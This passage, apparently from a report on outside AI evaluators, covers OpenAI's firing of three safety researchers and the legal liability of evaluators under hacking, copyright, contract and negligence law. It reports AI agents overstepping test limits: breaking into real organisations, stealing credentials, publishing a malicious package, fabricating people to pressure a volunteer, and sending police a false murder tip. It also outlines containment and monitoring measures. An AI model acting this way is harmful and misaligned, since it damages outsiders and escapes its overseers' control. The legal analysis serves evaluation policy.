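An evaluator also depends on the developer's employees, who have contracts of their own. News emerged on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, in which Korbak was METR's main technical contact.

The three published their accounts a week later, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports them alongside OpenAI's. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. This implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express'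 *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he adds that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. If she is right, OpenAI left in place the kind of leftover access that it would want to remove for an evaluator.

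OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired all broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, the company accuses them of passing on sensitive information, some of it to an outside review group, without following the proper procedure. A statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* says an internal investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it agrees with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which include continuing to work with outside researchers.

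Outsiders can't determine which account is right. OpenAI has not published which documents it thinks the researchers mishandled, and says it generally keeps employment matters private. The researchers have an interest in their own version, and METR, which might know what Korbak told it, declined to comment. Both accounts could be partly true if the three shared something through the wrong channel and managers already resented their criticism.

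The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. An engineer whom OpenAI asks to help Apollo now knows that the main contact for the last big investigation lost his job, and that he says it was over how he talked to the evaluators. A cautious engineer will answer only what the evaluators ask. If employees are afraid to correct them, evaluators will make more mistakes like METR's over the agent's name.

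OpenAI's list of approved employees could help protect the people on it, because they can show that the company authorised them to talk to evaluators. It would protect them better if it also stated which subjects and documents they may discuss. It doesn't protect employees who aren't on it. The Forum's open letter asks for candid conversations with staff, but it asks for protection from retaliation only for evaluators.

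## Who is liable when access goes wrong?

Evaluators run legal risks as well as commercial ones. Tomasz might open a folder he has no right to see, or a thief might get into his account. His test might damage a stranger's website, or Larkfield's report might miss a fault that later hurts somebody. No court appears to have decided such a case involving an outside AI evaluator, so lawyers have to reason from older cases and from disputes over developers' own tests. Most of the relevant law is American because most frontier developers are American, and much of it varies by state.

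### When an evaluator exceeds its permission

Suppose Tomasz is allowed to query checkpoint 3 until Friday. On Wednesday he uses it to polish his sister's job application. On Thursday he finds that a badly configured server also gives him access to a folder of training data, and he copies the folder.

Both acts probably breach Larkfield's contract, so the developer can end the access and claim for any loss. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, treats the two acts differently. It makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The victim can also sue, but usually only if it lost at least $5,000 within a year.

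The Supreme Court narrowed the second offence in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use for his work. The court decided by six votes to three that he had not broken the CFAA. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorised access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, not by using a permitted database for a forbidden purpose.

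Tomasz didn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when he worked on the job application, because he was authorized to access what he used. It is less clear whether he violated it by accessing the training data. The contract put that folder off limits, but the server didn't block him. In Van Buren v. United States, the Supreme Court left open whether a contract alone can make access unauthorized or whether a technical barrier is required. If the server blocks everything outside the agreed scope, neither the developer nor the evaluator faces this question.

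It is also unclear whether using a clever prompt to get round a model's refusal counts as unauthorised access under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar) examines how the Act applies to AI red teaming. An evaluator with a contract can settle the matter by having the contract state that attempts to defeat the safeguards are authorised.

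A second law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids breaking a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as encryption on a program's source code. The owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act without proving any loss. If a court treated each of Tomasz's 400 prompts as a separate act, damages could reach $1 million. That seems unlikely, because getting an answer out of a model doesn't obviously give access to a copyrighted work. Section 1201 also exempts security testing done with the permission of the computer's owner.

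In 2024 researchers asked the US Copyright Office for a new exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in AI systems. The office recommended refusing it, largely because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' terms of service and account bans. If so, the companies can remove most of these difficulties.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith testing from legal action or account suspension. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and 22 other experts proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI developers offer two kinds. According to Albert and colleagues, the group worried that it was unclear how laws such as the CFAA apply to products like ChatGPT.

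Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical one, it would promise not to close their accounts for that testing. A developer can't easily tell a researcher asking about nerve agents from a criminal, so the group suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, or that researchers could register in advance and appeal against a suspension.

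Speakers at an October 2024 workshop backed the idea, according to the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, added that a tester who finds a flaw in a model may not know whom to tell, because the flaw affects the model's developer and every company that has built a product on the model.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, a disclosure programme with legal protection at each developer, and a shared centre that would pass reports to every company affected.

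Companies and officials have adopted parts of this:

- The US Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Its policy covers security flaws, so a test for political bias might fall outside it, and it doesn't stop a company from suing.
- OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to take legal action against people who report security flaws under their disclosure policies.
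- HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised and to waive conflicting terms of service.
- The EU's Code of Practice protects the evaluators whom its signatories admit after a model's release.

A developer can only give up its own claims. If Tomasz's test reaches a server owned by a cloud company, the developer's promise doesn't bind the cloud company or a prosecutor.

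Safe harbours matter most to researchers who test public products uninvited. Larkfield relies on them less because it has a contract, but a contract can offer less protection than a public policy. If the contract permits only a list of named actions, Tomasz could be less protected when testing checkpoint 3 than a stranger testing the released model, unless it also covers honest mistakes that he reports promptly.

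### When a stolen account leaks a model or secrets

Suppose a thief takes over Tomasz's account and downloads a file of activations and a document on training methods. The thief has broken the CFAA and trade secret law but may be impossible to find, so the developer tries to hold Larkfield liable.

A developer's claim against an evaluator depends mainly on their contract. Brundage and colleagues point out that such contracts are rarely public. The closest published text is OpenAI's security terms for subcontractors, which apply to firms that provide professional services to OpenAI or on its behalf and do not mention evaluators. OpenAI might treat a paid testing firm as a supplier, but a non-profit that tests for free may well sign different terms. The published terms are still an example of what a developer asks for when it can set the conditions.

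A subcontractor must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of learning of, or reasonably suspecting, a security incident. It must also contain the breach, preserve the evidence, and repay OpenAI's reasonable remediation costs, "subject to any liability limits in the Agreement". The examples given are customer notices, call centres and credit monitoring, which fit a leak of customers' personal data much better than a leak of training methods, where the main loss comes from competitors learning those methods. OpenAI would probably have to claim that loss under the main contract's confidentiality clause.

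The subcontractor also may not tell a regulator or any other outsider about an incident involving OpenAI's data or systems unless OpenAI directs it to or the law requires it. An evaluator should be wary of signing this term because it could prevent the evaluator from warning other developers. If a thief used one stolen login to reach several developers' systems, Larkfield would need to warn all of them the same day.

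Three other provisions determine who pays. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, often including claims that outsiders bring against it. A liability cap limits how much a party can owe. Insurance pays for losses the evaluator can't afford. OpenAI's security terms refer to liability limits without giving a figure, and they don't require insurance. The main agreement may cover both.

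Say the leak costs the developer $20 million. Larkfield has $400,000 in savings and an insurance policy that pays up to $3 million for such claims.

| Contract | Larkfield owes | Insurer pays | Larkfield pays | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $20 million | $3 million | $400,000, and it closes | $16.6 million |
| Cap at the limit of the insurance | $3 million | $3 million | Nothing | $17 million |
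| Cap at one year's fees | $600,000 | $600,000 | Nothing | $19.4 million |

A developer that insists on unlimited liability instead of a cap at the insurance limit gains $400,000 but loses an evaluator. The developer seems to have little reason to want this, except as a threat. Caps based on fees are common in business contracts but work badly for evaluators that accept no payment, because their cap would be zero.

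How much a developer can recover also depends on the exclusions in the contract and the insurance policy. Many liability caps exclude breaches of confidentiality, which is what the developer would be claiming for. Cyber insurance often covers the cost of responding to a break-in but not the value of lost trade secrets. Some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks altogether, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject those requests quickly.

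A small non-profit therefore could not pay for a serious leak. Even the $600,000 in credits that a thief used with METR's stolen key equals 30% of Larkfield's yearly income, though they presumably cost the developer less to provide. Larkfield would also struggle to afford some of the precautions. OpenAI expects subcontractors to hire outsiders to attack their systems, keep security logs for at least a year and obtain regular independent security assessments. A developer that wants these precautions from a five-person evaluator may have to provide the equipment itself or have the work done on its own premises.

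If the contract did not address liability, the developer could sue Larkfield for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Many US courts are reluctant to allow such claims between businesses for purely financial loss. A judge might also ask why the developer let one account download so much. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, which gives developers another reason to check an evaluator's security in advance.

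### When a test harms an outsider

Tests have already harmed outsiders. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations from a test environment run by the evaluator Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the prompt wrongly stated that the models had no internet access.

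In the most serious case, a model stole credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model put a malicious package in a public registry of Python software, and 15 real computers ran it within about an hour. Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, also from an Irregular test, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. Meta's and OpenAI's models also reached the public internet during Irregular's tests, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*.

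#### What the victim could claim

One of the hacked companies would most likely sue for negligence. Lawyers quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* say the company would have to show that the AI lab failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. As such incidents become more common, defendants will find it harder to argue that they were unforeseeable.

The company could sue both Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic accepts that both sides missed the fault, and that checking every internet connection beforehand and monitoring the logs live could have helped. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* blames a human oversight for the fictional target's name matching a real website. It says that Irregular notified the affected parties and fixed the problem, but doesn't mention compensation.

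Anthropic also wrote that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That statement probably wouldn't prevent Anthropic from asking Irregular to share the cost of a judgment. The victim would still have to prove its loss, and some states restrict negligence claims for purely financial harm.

A hacking charge would be difficult because the CFAA requires intent. The US law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a person who knowingly did what these agents did would have committed a crime, but that it is harder to say whether there was a crime when no person directed the agents. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) raises the same question about the companies behind the agents. The answer might change if Tomasz watched his agent break into a real website and let it continue, because it would then be hard for him to claim the break-in was an accident.

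British law may have a similar gap. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 doesn't clearly cover the negligent or reckless release of a system that can cause real harm online. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, asks whether this should be an offence.

American prosecutors can generally decide which cases to take, even after a hacked company files a complaint. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted by SC Media, argues that prosecutors must investigate once they receive such a complaint, which may be true in some countries.

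Some legal claims can arise without anyone breaking into a system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July test in which one agent invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused. GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. Lowenstein Sandler, another US law firm, thinks breach of contract may be the most immediate ground for a claim in a case like this, and also lists misrepresentation to real people. But the institute found no real-world harm, so there would be little to claim. An American victim might also have to overcome the immunity that foreign governments have in US courts.

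#### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can sue even when individual losses are small. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, which he calls "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

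California's lawsuit against OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack alleges public nuisance, meaning something that endangers or obstructs the whole community, and fraud, based on what OpenAI told the public about its safety work. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as saying that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. He wants a court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he objects to, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says he is singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

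OpenAI ran that test itself. If Larkfield had run it, the nuisance claim might apply to Larkfield, because that claim concerns who created the danger. The claim about misleading the public would be much weaker against Larkfield, which makes no promises to consumers and, as a non-profit, has no profits to give up. The state would probably still want to sue the developer. If a company advertised careful testing and then gave an attack model without safeguards to a badly secured evaluator, the state could make much the same argument that the company had misled the public.

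#### Anthropic's October report

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported milder cases from its own evaluations and internal use. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes one in which Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the form with a claim to have seen someone near the scene.

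Before a model sent police a fake murder tip, Anthropic had told it not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not barred it from submitting forms, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). Pennsylvania law makes it an offence for "a person" to knowingly make a false report to the police, but a model isn't a person, and nobody at Anthropic appears to have known about the tip at the time.

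The result would be the same if Tomasz had run the test without watching it. If he had read the tip and let the model send it, prosecutors would have a person who knew. Geo News also mentions two cases in which Claude obtained public data without paying the usual fee. In those cases, the agency could at least ask for the fee, starting with whoever ran the test.

In practice, using an outside evaluator would mainly affect how the victim is notified. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard on 7 October, according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable, and White House officials said that AI companies' duty to notify those affected and repair the damage was "not optional". With an outside evaluator, the developer might have the prompts while the evaluator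 had the record of websites the model visited, so each might wait for the other to notice. A ban on telling outsiders, like the one in OpenAI's subcontractor terms, could delay the warning further.

#### What a contract can change

A contract between Larkfield and a developer can set out which of them ultimately pays if a hacked company sues, and it can specify the precautions that a court would later ask about. The company can still sue either of them, regardless of the contract.

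Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the precautions it now asks of everyone who tests its unreleased models with fewer cyber safeguards:

- The test runs in a sealed environment without internet access by default, and the evaluator checks this before every evaluation.
- Beforehand, the evaluator has the model try to escape, under close supervision, and confirms that the task is solvable.
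- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed, as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment.
- A monitor watches the run live and ends it if the model goes out of bounds.

If Larkfield agreed to these rules and skipped the check, the developer could claim breach of contract, and the hacked company could use the omission as evidence of carelessness. If Larkfield followed them all, it would have a fairly good defence, though following one company's rules doesn't prove that the rules were adequate. The developer also has duties. Anthropic's prompt contained the false statement about internet access, and an evaluator shouldn't have to indemnify a developer for the developer's mistake.

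Testing contracts also tend to cover a particular engagement but not the equipment used for it. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a column in SC Media, asks whether an evaluator that finds a faulty setting three months later could tell each customer which of its tests used it. An evaluator that can't do this may be unable to warn people harmed by its tests, or to show that others weren't.

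### When an audit misses a defect

Suppose Larkfield reports that a developer's monitors cover all its products, but overlooks one. A hospital reads the report and buys that product. An intruder then uses the product to lock the hospital's records, which costs the hospital $3 million.

The developer hired Larkfield, so it can sue for careless work, subject to any liability cap. The hospital has no contract with Larkfield. Courts have dealt with this problem in accounting since *Ultramares v. Touche*, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. Touche, an accounting firm, had certified that a rubber importer was worth about $1 million when it was insolvent. The firm supplied 32 signed copies of the balance sheet, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders, but without knowing which lenders. Ultramares lent the importer money and lost it.

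In Ultramares v. Touche, the court refused to hold the accountants liable for negligence alone. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class", because one slip in an audit could lead to claims from anyone who read it. However, the court let Ultramares pursue a claim for fraud, which can include certifying something without genuinely believing it.

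American states have since gone different ways.

| Approach | When an outsider can claim for a careless audit | The hospital's chances |
|---|---|---|
| New York, since *Credit Alliance* (1985) | The auditor knew that this outsider would rely on the report for a particular purpose, and dealt with it in a way that showed this | Poor, unless Larkfield had dealt with the hospital |
| California, since *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), and many other states | The auditor knew the client wanted the report to influence a limited group in a particular kind of transaction | Fair, if the developer ordered the report to show to hospitals |
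| A few states, at times | The auditor could reasonably foresee that such a person would rely on the report | Good |

Under any of them, the hospital must also show that it relied on the report and that a careful auditor would have found the gap. Larkfield can improve its position by stating in the report who it is for, what Larkfield examined and how far readers can rely on it.

These cases concern lost money, but courts are more willing to compensate people for physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, because the magazine had put its seal of approval on the shoes. If a patient died because the hospital's records were locked, the family might therefore have a better claim against Larkfield than the hospital would, even if they had never read the report.

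When a manufacturer can't pay, people harmed by its products may sue the inspector instead. The inspection company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality controls of PIP, a French breast implant maker that secretly used cheap industrial silicone. After PIP collapsed in 2010, many women with the implants sued TÜV Rheinland. The EU's top court ruled in 2017 that an inspector didn't generally have to make surprise visits or test the implants, but had to act on signs that something was wrong. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

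The new AI audit laws don't appear to settle what auditors owe to outsiders. The Illinois Act's bar on private suits presumably wouldn't block ordinary negligence claims. In many states, someone with a public duty to provide information can be liable to everyone the duty is meant to protect. The hospital might argue that a compulsory audit creates such a duty. Larkfield could answer that the Act places the duty to have an audit on the developer, and that the full report goes to the developer, not the public.

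### Should the law shield auditors?

One argument for shielding evaluators from liability is that most are so small that a single judgment could close them. The harm from a frontier model could be thousands of times larger than the fee for an audit. Evaluators that fear being sued may also refuse the hardest work or write reports too cautious to be useful. The developer built the model, controls most of the evidence and has far more money, so it seems fairer for the developer to pay.

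But outsiders have few ways to make an auditor careful, and the developer that hires it may prefer a lenient one. If injured people can't sue, the auditor's main reason to be thorough is its reputation, and its errors may never be discovered. A liability shield could also attract firms that sell quick approvals. As the PIP case shows, victims may have nobody else to claim from.

Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours that protect good-faith auditing without creating a liability gap, provided the auditor follows established best practices. This protection makes most sense against the developer's own claims over the testing, since barring them does the public little harm. Protection against claims by injured outsiders needs more care. A legislature could cap an auditor's liability at the amount of a compulsory insurance policy, make the developer pay the rest, and exclude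 fraud and recklessness from the cap.

The best-practices condition would be hard to apply today. An evaluator could meet every item on the checklist of AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, and still run a careless test.
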